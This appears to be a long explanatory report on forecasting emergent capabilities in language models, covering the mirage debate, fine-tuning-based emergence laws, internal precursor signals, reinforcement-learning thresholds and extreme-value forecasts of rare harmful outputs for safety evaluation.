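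Another example is question answering in Persian. The largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models, with 175 billion and 137 billion parameters, did about as well as guessing. Google's PaLM beat chance with only 62 billion parameters and less training computation than either, though its 8-billion version did not. Wei and colleagues found 14 BIG-bench tasks on which the 62-billion PaLM succeeded and the two larger models failed. They suspect the difference came from PaLM's design and its better training data, which included more multilingual text and code. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a capability will emerge at the same parameter count or amount of training computation in another developer's models.

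A flat curve can also mislead people about why a model fails. Word in Context, a benchmark outside BIG-bench, tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later did better than chance without that change, with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training computation.

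### The mirage argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the jumps come mostly from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters *N*, with constants *c* and α (α is negative). The probability of getting one token right is then

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

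If an answer is *L* tokens long, the scorer gives credit only when every token is right, and errors are independent, the expected accuracy is

accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L

For an answer of ten tokens, consider five models, each with about half the loss per token of the one before:

| Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Average wrong tokens out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
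| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.89 | 0.41 | 5.9 | 0.01% |
| 0.45 | 0.64 | 3.6 | 1.2% |
| 0.22 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the first model to the last, but the share of fully correct answers is almost zero for the first two models and then rises sharply. On a test of 50 questions, the first two models would probably both score zero, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly on a graph. Schaeffer and colleagues name two causes besides the scoring rule. Small tests can't detect the low success rates of weak models, and developers train few large models, so there are few points on the part of the curve where the score rises.

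The researchers tested the idea on GPT-3 models by asking for products of two-digit numbers and sums of four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, the models seemed to acquire the skill suddenly on problems with four- or five-digit answers. When the researchers instead counted the edits needed to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest model had an accuracy above chance. However, only four sizes were publicly available, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. The results fit a smooth curve, but they can't rule out an abrupt change between those two sizes.

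For a wider check, Schaeffer and colleagues scored the BIG-bench results with an "emergence score", roughly a curve's total rise divided by its typical step from one model to the next. A curve that climbs evenly over nine steps scores 9, while one that stays nearly flat and then leaps can score in the hundreds. Of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five produced a high score. In a separate list that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grade, two metrics that give no credit for a near miss. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench tasks use those metrics, because if nearly every task did, nearly every emergent ability would appear under them too. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls the cut-off of 100 for counting a curve as emergent notably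 strict.

Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced apparent jumps by changing how they scored small networks that compress and rebuild photographs. The networks' average error falls smoothly as they get larger. But if a picture counts as rebuilt only when its error is below a cut-off, the same networks appear to gain the ability suddenly.

The paper concludes only that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it explicitly allows that others may be real. Schaeffer went further in an article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, where he suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities.

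### Replies to the argument

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument a year earlier. They noted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress, and found that on all six emergent BIG-bench tasks they examined, the loss improved while the scores were still near chance. They concluded that small models do improve in ways the scores don't show, but that this didn't let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

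They also tried metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. Three tasks still showed a jump. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Schaeffer and colleagues later showed by simulation that BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, a version of ROUGE, can fall sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly.

A stronger reply is that some outcomes are all or nothing. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that in many practical and policy settings, the metric that matters most may be discontinuous. For example, a program meant to break into a server may do nothing if two in ten of its tokens are wrong. Someone defending the server wants to know when such programs will start to work, so they need to forecast the jump in the last column of the table,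 whatever causes it.

The mirage argument could still help that defender if a smooth measure made the jump predictable, as it does in the table. A forecaster who had results from only the first two models, and who knew that the loss would halve again, could have predicted the third model's 11%. But to measure the probability that the models give the right answer, the forecaster needs to know that answer token by token. This is feasible for an arithmetic problem, which has one right answer, but a working attack can take countless forms, and evaluators may not have an example of any.

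Long answers also magnify small errors in the forecast. If a program has 1,000 tokens and each must be right, a model with 99.9% accuracy per token writes a working program 37% of the time, and one with 99.5% accuracy does so 0.7% of the time. A forecaster would have to predict the accuracy per token to within a few tenths of a percentage point to tell a dangerous model from a nearly harmless one. In practice, many programs can be written in more than one way, and a model can test and repair its own code. This makes success more likely, but it also makes the simple formula less accurate.

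Some jumps in performance still appear under a continuous metric. Snell and colleagues scored models on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, by the probability each model assigned to the right answer, which can vary continuously. Performance on both stayed flat up to a threshold and then rose. They cite two other groups with similar findings. These results are direct evidence against the view that a continuous metric always reveals steady progress, but they don't show how common the exceptions are.

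In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply to the critics, Wei argued that researchers cannot easily predict emergence by extrapolating the curves of smaller models. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists also thought the mirage paper had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

### How wrong answers spoil a multiple-choice forecast

Schaeffer himself soon found a limit to the smooth metrics. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced multiple-choice scores through each step of their calculation to find where their link with training computation weakens. The study used twelve benchmarks and five model families, with models of up to 13 billion parameters.

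The calculation starts with the log of the probability that a model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could write. Undoing the log gives the probability itself. The scorer then considers only the listed options and divides by their total:

share of correct option = p(correct) / (p(correct) + sum of p(each wrong option))

Accuracy is 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise. For each question in ARC Challenge, a science test, the researchers calculated how strongly the result at each step correlated with computation across the models in a family. At the start, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. After the division by the total, only 40% did. Converting the shares to accuracy reduced the correlations again.

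The wrong options therefore cause most of the damage. Suppose a larger model doubles the probability of the correct option from 0.02 to 0.04, as a scaling law predicted. If the probability of the only other option rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the correct option's share falls from 67% to 44%, and the larger model gets the question wrong. Wei and colleagues had seen a related pattern in three emergent multiple-choice tasks. The average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together as the models grew, and accuracy rose at the scale where the two diverged.

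In the 2023 paper, LaMDA's jumps disappeared when performance was measured with the Brier score, a smooth measure based on squared error. In the 2024 study, the Brier score did not restore the lost predictability, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A metric can therefore remove a jump from a graph and still be difficult to forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options as well, and think that scaling laws for them might be achievable. Their correlations describe single questions, and averaging over many questions makes trends clearer. The study cites earlier work in which totals over dozens of benchmarks scaled more regularly than results on individual tasks.

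### Predicting BIG-bench from its own records

If the jumps were unpredictable, a program trained on BIG-bench results should do badly on the tasks that jumped. Ye, Fu and colleagues tested this in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), using 56,143 results from 51 models in six families. They trained programs to predict each score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the model family, the number of parameters, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt.

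The best predictor, a small neural network, explained more than 95% of the variance in a randomly held-out tenth of the results, with a typical error below 0.05. It explained 94% of the variance on the tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent and 95% on the others. The modified arithmetic task, a standard example of a sudden jump, was among the five most predictable.

These figures are less impressive than they look because a random split leaves close relatives of the hidden result in the training data. If the data include a model's scores on a task with one and three worked examples, the predictor can estimate the model's score with two. It can also use the size at which one model family's score jumps to predict a jump at a similar size in another family. Ye and colleagues say this probably explains their success with arithmetic. They expect that predicting a jump from a task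 description alone would still be hard.

They therefore tried harder splits. In the hardest, they hid every result for certain model families on certain tasks, although the training data still included those families on other tasks and other families on those tasks. The share of variance that the predictor explained fell to 86%. Overestimates were common, and the predictor sometimes forecast a jump that did not occur. Even with the random split, scores for larger models were harder to predict than scores for smaller ones.

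None of the main tests required a forecast for models larger than any in the records. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly studied interpolation, in which every model size and task appears somewhere in the training data. They also excluded tasks on which all models had zero accuracy, so the study provides no evidence about the tasks that matter most for late-emerging capabilities.

### Choosing tasks by the shape of their curves

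Researchers chose the tasks on the well-known lists of emergent abilities because performance on them had already jumped. The lists can't show how often jumps occur, because they leave out the tasks where performance didn't jump. They also can't show that the jumps were impossible to forecast, because nobody had recorded a forecast and seen it fail.

Wei and colleagues did better than a list, because an appendix to their paper sorts all 210 BIG-bench tasks by the shape of their curves. My own count would be of little use without the categories, so the totals are below:

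| Shape of the curve | Number of tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Improves smoothly with scale | 58 |
| Jumps with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 |
| Jumps only with PaLM | 42 |
| Flat, with no model above chance | 45 |
| Other (such as noisy results or scores unrelated to scale) | 40 |

By this classification, 67 of the 210 tasks (32%) had jumped, 42 of them only with PaLM. Before PaLM, every model did about as well as guessing on those 42 tasks and on the 45 flat ones. Those scores would have given a forecaster little basis for predicting which of the 87 tasks would jump.

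The type of task did not help much in predicting sudden jumps either. Wei and colleagues compared the keywords contributors had attached to their tasks and found no clear trend. A relatively low share of arithmetic and mathematics tasks were emergent, even though some of the first jumps had appeared in those areas.

The 32% is still not a general rate for new capabilities. Two of the paper's co-authors classified the curves by eye, and other people might sort them differently. For example, they list the task about chemical elements as smooth, but Schaeffer and colleagues reproduce a BIG-bench curve for it as a published example of emergence. Some tests are also so small that luck affects the scores. One emergent task, on logical arguments, has 32 questions, so a model that is right half the time will often score nine percentage points too high or too low. Contributors also chose the tasks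 for their research interest, so the tasks are not a fair sample of what people will ask models to do, or of what might be dangerous.

Searching many curves also turns up some jumps by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues note that BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families. They estimate around a million combinations, but multiplying these figures gives about 88,000, and most tasks don't use every metric. Even so, if random noise made one curve in a thousand look emergent, 88,000 curves would yield about 88 false examples.

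A fair test would fix the tasks, the metric and the definition of a jump before anyone sees the larger models' results, and would count the tasks that stay flat as well as those that improve. Wei and colleagues came close to this when they named the 45 flat tasks as candidates for future emergence. But they gave no dates, scales or probabilities, so later results could not show whether the prediction was well calibrated.

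### What research in 2025 and 2026 has settled

Both camps accept that a scoring rule can turn steady progress into an apparent jump, and that a model's loss on a task can improve while its score stays at chance. Recent work has not settled how many jumps remain once researchers allow for these effects. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports results consistent with a real transition inside the models, but from too few models to support a definite conclusion.

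Some researchers now look for the cause inside the models instead of comparing metrics. Michaud and colleagues hypothesize, in their quantization model, that a model learns a very large number of separate skills, each of them abruptly. If each of 10,000 skills accounts for a ten-thousandth of the fall in the loss, the total loss falls smoothly even though the model learns every skill suddenly. Performance on a task that needs several of these skills will stay near chance until the model learns the last one. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues called the idea very interesting and thought that whether it explains emergent abilities merited more study.

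*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) offers experimental support for abrupt learning. The researchers intervened on a few attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on, and made a capability appear earlier than it would have naturally. This suggests that a small internal change can be enough to produce a capability. The paper also describes emergence as random. If the timing varies by chance between training runs, even a perfect prediction method could give only a probability that the next model will have the capability, and a single surprise would not show that the method had failed.

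## Forecasting emergence by fine-tuning weaker models

If every existing model scores at chance on a task, forecasters have no trend to extrapolate. In 2024, Snell and colleagues defined a problem they call emergence prediction, which they say they were the first to pose. Using only models that are still at chance on a task, the forecaster must predict how much better a later model has to be to score above chance. They fine-tune the weak models on the task, measure how much this helps, and use the results to estimate that point for models without fine-tuning.

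Snell and colleagues measure how good a model is by its average loss on ordinary text (its pretraining loss). They found that models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters did about equally well on a task whenever their losses were equal. A developer can therefore use copies of one model saved at different points in its training (checkpoints) as a series of weaker and stronger models.

### Fitting an emergence law

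The forecaster first fine-tunes each checkpoint, which means training it further on examples of the task. This happens many times over, with the full set of examples and with smaller random samples. For any one amount of data, performance stays flat as the loss improves and then starts to rise:

performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the checkpoint's loss, and lower is better. E is the emergence point, the loss at which performance starts to rise. A model with a loss above E scores B, which is roughly the score from guessing. Below E, the score rises by A for each nat (the unit of loss) that the loss falls. If A is 50 percentage points, E is 1.8 and B is 25%, a model with a loss of 1.9 scores 25% and one with a loss of 1.6 scores 35%.

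Fine-tuning raises E, so weaker models get off the flat part of the curve, and more data raises it further. A second equation, the "emergence law", describes this shift:

E(D) = k · log(D)^α + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples. The constants k and α control how fast the emergence point moves as D grows, and C is what that point would be with a single example, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. The method fits A, B, k, α and C together to all the test results, with extra weight on the smallest datasets.

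The forecaster then sets D to the handful of worked examples in an ordinary prompt. With invented values of 0.05 for k, 1 for α and 1.75 for C, the law gives:

| Examples of the task | Emergence point (loss in nats) |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 2.21 |
| 1,000 | 2.10 |
| 300 | 2.04 |
| 5 (in a prompt) | 1.83 |

If the best checkpoint has a loss of 1.95, the forecaster can observe the first three emergence points directly. The fourth point is a forecast that loss will need to fall by another 0.12 nats before a prompt alone gets a model above chance.

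Nobody fully understands why fine-tuning moves the emergence point. Snell and colleagues found that changing the model's parameters seems to be essential. Even rank-1 LoRA, a very restricted update, moved the point about as far as full fine-tuning did on MMLU. Prefix tuning, which optimises a prefix to the prompt and leaves the parameters unchanged, hardly moved it. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning speeds up a change that more pretraining would have produced anyway, or brings out an ability the model already had.

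The second possibility is more urgent for a safety team, because it would mean that the weak model already has the capability and the prompt failed to elicit it. In either case, a developer who finds that 300 examples are enough has learned, without extrapolating, what anyone able to fine-tune the current model could do with it.

### Four tests and one open forecast

Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model from the open OpenLLaMA series, then used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions to find the true emergence points. They tested it on MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonsenseQA (everyday questions), and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). They counted a forecast as successful if it fell within 0.1 nats of the true emergence point.

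| Task | Forecast | Observed | Error | Longest successful lead in compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 2.3 times |

To measure how far ahead they could forecast emergence, the researchers removed the strongest checkpoints one at a time and repeated the forecast. They then compared the training compute of the strongest remaining checkpoint with that of the first model past the emergence point.

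All four forecasts fell within the 0.1 nats allowed for success, but that margin is generous. The longest-range MMLU forecast missed by 0.076 nats. Meta's 34-billion and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 models differ by that much, and the larger one took about twice the computation to train. A forecast that looks ahead by a factor of four in training computation can therefore be off by a factor of around two and still count as a success.

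Three forecasts put emergence slightly too early, but the CoLA forecast put it too late, which is the worse mistake in a warning system.

The stated uncertainty was too small. Snell and colleagues gave each of their four forecasts a 90% range, but the true emergence point fell outside the range for MMLU and CoLA. Ranges calculated a second way missed the same two. If the ranges were sound and the tasks independent, two or more misses would happen only about 5% of the time.

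The method can fail badly without warning. Leaving out the three strongest checkpoints raised the MMLU error from 0.041 to 0.66 nats. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out only the strongest one raised it from 0.003 to 0.99, and 95% of the forecasts in the uncertainty estimate were at least 0.86 nats off. The random choice of fine-tuning examples also affected the CommonsenseQA error, which was 0.035 with one set of samples and 1.56 with another.

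These tests were also backtests on tasks whose emergence points the researchers could look up. They compared two versions of the second equation on the same four tasks and preferred the one that generally predicted better, so the accuracy in the table is probably somewhat inflated.

Snell and colleagues made only one forecast of something unknown, and it concerned APPS, a difficult set of programming problems. LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved at most 0.16% of them. Fine-tuning moved the emergence point here too, and they used the law to predict emergence about 0.15 nats beyond the largest model. They converted this into a model size by fitting a three-parameter curve to only four published losses. Their estimate was about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, or 225 to 830 billion by the second method. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check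 it against. Newer models that solve such problems can't test the forecast, because it applies only to Meta's training recipe and data.

### How much time a factor of four buys

A lead in computation becomes a lead in time once one assumes how fast training computation grows. If it multiplies by *g* each year, a lead of *r* is worth

months = 12 · log(r) / log(g)

If computation grows fivefold each year, a factor of four gives about ten months of warning. By the same calculation, the warning is about six months for CoLA and five for CommonsenseQA. Slower growth gives more warning. If computation triples each year, a factor of four gives 15 months.

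Ten months would be enough to prepare safeguards, but the formula assumes that the computation used for the largest models grows smoothly. If a developer's next model uses ten times the computation of its last one, it will be beyond the fourfold horizon. The developer could still apply the method to checkpoints from the new run. In a 100-day run at a steady pace, a checkpoint taken a quarter of the way through leaves 75 days, minus the time needed for fine-tuning.

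Better data also makes capabilities emerge earlier without extra computation. The second OpenLLaMA series differs from the first mainly in its training text, and it rose above chance on MMLU at a weaker level of general text prediction than the first did. The law correctly forecast which series would emerge first, so it may help developers choose between datasets. If a safety team predicts the date of emergence from computation alone, that date can be too late.

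For comparison, Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4's performance across a factor of 1,000, or more than four years at the same growth rate. Those forecasts concerned tasks on which the smaller models had already begun to improve. Snell and colleagues write that their own results fall far short of that range, and that high-stakes uses may need forecasts that far ahead.

### Does a capability have one emergence point?

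The emergence law treats E as fixed for a given task and training recipe, but research since 2025 suggests that it depends partly on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a small trained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and replaced its final layers with random values. They made 80 such copies and trained each one further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions.

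With 5% of MMLU questions in the mixture, most copies scored near zero. With 10%, the copies split into two groups. One still scored near zero because it had not learned to give a valid answer, and the other scored 25% or higher. With more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around the level of guessing or better. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, so in this case the scoring rule did not create the split.

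*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports something similar in ordinary pretraining, using ten copies of each of five small models. Every copy with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to continue a repeated sequence, but at different times, and some copies of the smaller models never learned it. A forecaster with checkpoints from only one run, as Snell and colleagues had at each size, can't see this variation, which may be one reason their ranges were too narrow. A sounder forecast would give the probability that a model with a given loss has the capability.

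Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked for signals that don't require fine-tuning. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, they gave a model an expert's written solution and measured how well it predicted each next word. A model may predict these words well even if it could never have produced the solution itself. They used the first 80,000 steps of one training run to forecast accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks after 1.4 million steps, or about 18 times the computation. Their average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on general text loss.

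The 18-fold lead is much larger than the fourfold one, but it is for an easier task. Patel and colleagues fit their curve to the accuracy of early checkpoints, which is informative only if accuracy has already begun to change. They have not shown that the method can forecast accuracy on hard reasoning problems, and all these forecasts come from a single 7-billion-parameter model.

### Signals inside a training run

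Another approach is to watch for a change inside the model that comes before the capability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, preprint, July 2026) tests this on induction, the ability to continue a repeating sequence by copying what came next the first time. Earlier research found that models develop an attention head that attends to the preceding token before they become capable of induction, and Howe uses the formation of this head as the warning sign.

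Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only their random starting values. Induction emerged after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. A forecast based on the training settings, as in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), would predict the same step for all 30 models. The alarm ranked them almost exactly in the order that induction emerged (a rank correlation of 0.977), with a median lead of 975 steps, about 15% of the run. An alarm based on training loss ranked them equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Early improvement in the models' copying, which a benchmark would have measured, had no relation to when induction emerged.

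Howe used half the models to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and it contained the true date for all 15 of the others. Howe then applied the same rule to two new set-ups, where the interval contained the true date for 10 out of 10 models in the first and 9 out of 10 in the second.

To count false alarms, Howe also trained models that could never learn induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm did not go off for these models. But with a second language, designed so that attention to the preceding token was useful for other reasons, it went off in all ten models that could not learn induction. Howe removed these false alarms by requiring a small improvement in copying at the same time as the internal signal. The final count is zero false alarms in 33 such models, so the true rate could still be as high as about 9%.

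The fixed lead of 975 steps did not hold when the learning rate or batch size changed. Across 80 models, the alarm came at about 84% of the time to emergence, and a new forecast interval based on this proportion was correct for all five models in a further test. If the proportion held in a large run where a capability emerged on day 60, the alarm would come on about day 51.

Howe lists "Frontier applicability" under the heading "Not established". Most worrying capabilities have no known precursor, and a laboratory trains its largest model once, with no disabled copies for comparison. The paper has one author and names no peer-reviewed venue, and Howe registered the predictions in a personal code repository, not with a third party. Its careful treatment of false alarms is still valuable, because a warning signal's false-alarm rate is unknown until someone tests it on models without the capability.

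There is some evidence of internal precursors in larger models. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) describes a geometric signal in a 2.8-billion-parameter model that appeared roughly 49,000 training steps before the model began to succeed at a logical-deduction task. Seven easier benchmarks had no such precursor. The researchers found the deduction task by screening for one that emerged late, so the result is a single promising case and not yet a forecast.

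### Applying the method to dangerous capabilities

A safety team can use an emergence law only to predict capabilities it has already thought to test for, and each one takes many fine-tuning runs. The numbers of checkpoints and data samples that Snell and colleagues list imply 78 runs for MMLU and 189 for CoLA. Outside evaluators usually could not do this work, because companies rarely share the intermediate checkpoints of their best models.

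The team also needs enough training examples. In the four tests, the smallest useful samples often had a few hundred, but larger samples mattered too. Without the two largest sizes, the MMLU forecast was off by a full nat. Thousands of solved programming problems are easy to find, but nobody should assemble thousands of worked examples of making a pathogen more dangerous, and fine-tuning on them would create the model the team fears. Harmless substitutes avoid this, but then the team is forecasting performance on the substitute, and the main weakness becomes construct validity, or how well the substitute measures the dangerous capability.

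If fine-tuning has no effect, the method gives no forecast, and the team can't tell whether its models are far from the capability or its examples are poor. Rows of zeros on a benchmark pose a similar problem. When the method does work, it predicts when performance will first rise above chance, which may be well before a model is good enough to do harm.

Finally, the forecast works only if loss relates to capability in the next model as it does in current ones. Snell and colleagues tested only transformers that differed in size and amount of data, and warn that the law may not hold for other architectures or training methods. Across 18 reasoning models from six families, Patel and colleagues found that general text loss had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with performance on hard benchmarks. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that small-model experiments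 can never show by themselves that their results extend to large models. Checking this requires a larger experiment, which for a dangerous capability means training the very model whose capabilities were supposed to be forecast before it was trained.

### Capabilities from reinforcement learning and tools

Since the first emergence laws were published, developers have shifted much of their effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as its predecessor, o1. So two models with the same pretraining loss can now have very different abilities.

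Pretraining loss may still be one of two variables needed to predict emergence in models trained with reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, pretraining loss predicted final performance well, and they saw a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. An emergence law for such models would also need to include the amount of reinforcement learning, and the emergence point would become a line across the two variables.

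The second axis is less dependable than the first. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that curves fitted to the early part of a run closely matched its final results on problems of the same kind. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) extended two runs to nearly twice the compute used to fit the curves and tested them on other benchmarks. One kept improving steadily while the other levelled off, so no single curve fit both. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no scaling law holds for arbitrary environments.

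Reinforcement learning also turns rare behaviours into reliable ones, which offers a different way to forecast. Training has nothing to strengthen until an attempt succeeds. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) found that learning stalled if the starting model never produced a correct answer, but that adding easier problems allowed the model to learn. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a model that was first warmed up with partial credit, then stayed below 1% success for about 450 steps before suddenly finding the key strategy.

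Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, worked out how many successes it takes in a simple puzzle world. Their training method gives the model a group of *N* attempts at each problem, and a group can teach the rare action only if at least one attempt uses it and wins. If *p* is the chance that one attempt does so, the expected number of successful groups is the sum, over all groups in the run, of

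1 − (1 − p)^N

In 400 runs with small models, the chance that a model would learn the action rose with the expected total number of successful groups. It was 10% when the expected total was 10, 50% at about 35, and 90% at 80. The expected total and the resulting odds can both be calculated before training starts. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned an action that no run had learned on the original budget, and the predicted number was 15.1.

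Suppose the same threshold held for a model that succeeds at a dangerous task once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who made 100 attempts would see no successes 99% of the time, yet training on about 22,000 groups of 16 attempts would give even odds of making the behaviour routine. The threshold of 35 changed with the training recipe, and the models had at most 85 million parameters, so the figure itself won't transfer. But the calculation shows why a forecaster needs to know how small a success rate is, not just that a test recorded zero.

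Giving a model a code interpreter or a search engine doesn't change its pretraining loss, but may raise its performance from chance to competence. In the first equation, L stays the same while E changes. Each emergence point therefore applies only to one set of tools, and a forecast made for a model working alone is weak evidence of how the same model will perform as an agent. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning on a single task may help less when an agent has to combine many skills. Neither they nor Patel and colleagues tested their methods on agents.

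## Forecasting outcomes too rare for a test set to show

Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 independent trials of a model and sees no failures. If the model fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. A model at that bound would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses.

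If a large number *n* of trials produces no failures, the bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. A hundred attempts at each of ten questions make 1,000 trials but give weak evidence about an eleventh question.

A record of passes and failures also leaves out how likely the model was to fail on each question. A model may answer two dangerous questions safely even though it had a one-in-a-hundred chance of answering the first harmfully and a one-in-a-billion chance with the second. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such differences to forecast failures that have not happened yet.

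### From near misses to a forecast

The method starts with a test set of 100 to 1,000 queries and estimates each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query produces a given behaviour. If the behaviour is writing one particular sentence, the evaluator can multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentence's successive tokens. This gives the exact probability without sampling, even if it is one in a billion. For a broader behaviour, such as giving any useful instructions, the evaluator has to generate many answers to each query and count the ones that show the behaviour.

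The next step turns each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Riskier queries have higher scores. The score can take any value, so extending a trend in it never leads to a probability below 0 or above 1. The evaluator then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log(share of queries that score above ψ) ≈ a · ψ + b

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods larger than any on record, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest values in big samples tends towards one of three shapes, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the shape called Gumbel, for which the logarithm on the left falls in a nearly straight line at high scores. To forecast the riskiest of 100,000 queries, the evaluator finds the score at which the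 line gives a share of 1 in 100,000 and converts that score back into a probability.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. A line through those two points gives the other three rows of this table:

| Share of queries at least this risky | −log p | Score | Elicitation probability |
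| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.41 to the score, which cuts −log *p* by a third.

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities, including worst-query risk and behaviour frequency. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the queries in a deployment, which in the example is about 1.7% for 100,000 queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the forecast is about one query in 2.6 million.

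Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

In the example, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 12% for 100,000 queries and 74% for a million. A deployment can therefore be likely to produce a harmful answer even though no single query is.

The forecast depends heavily on a few queries. If the 1-in-1,000 query had a probability of 0.005% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 query would fall from 1.7% to 0.6%.

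### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments tested whether models would give out information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a language model wrote 100,000 queries, which the researchers divided into small test sets and "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and their base models. The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so relies mostly on typical queries.

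They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was ten times too high or too low:

| Forecast | Average error, tail method | Average error, log-normal baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail method's forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of about 50, and the baseline's by a factor of about 250. The tail method came within a factor of 10 of the actual risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

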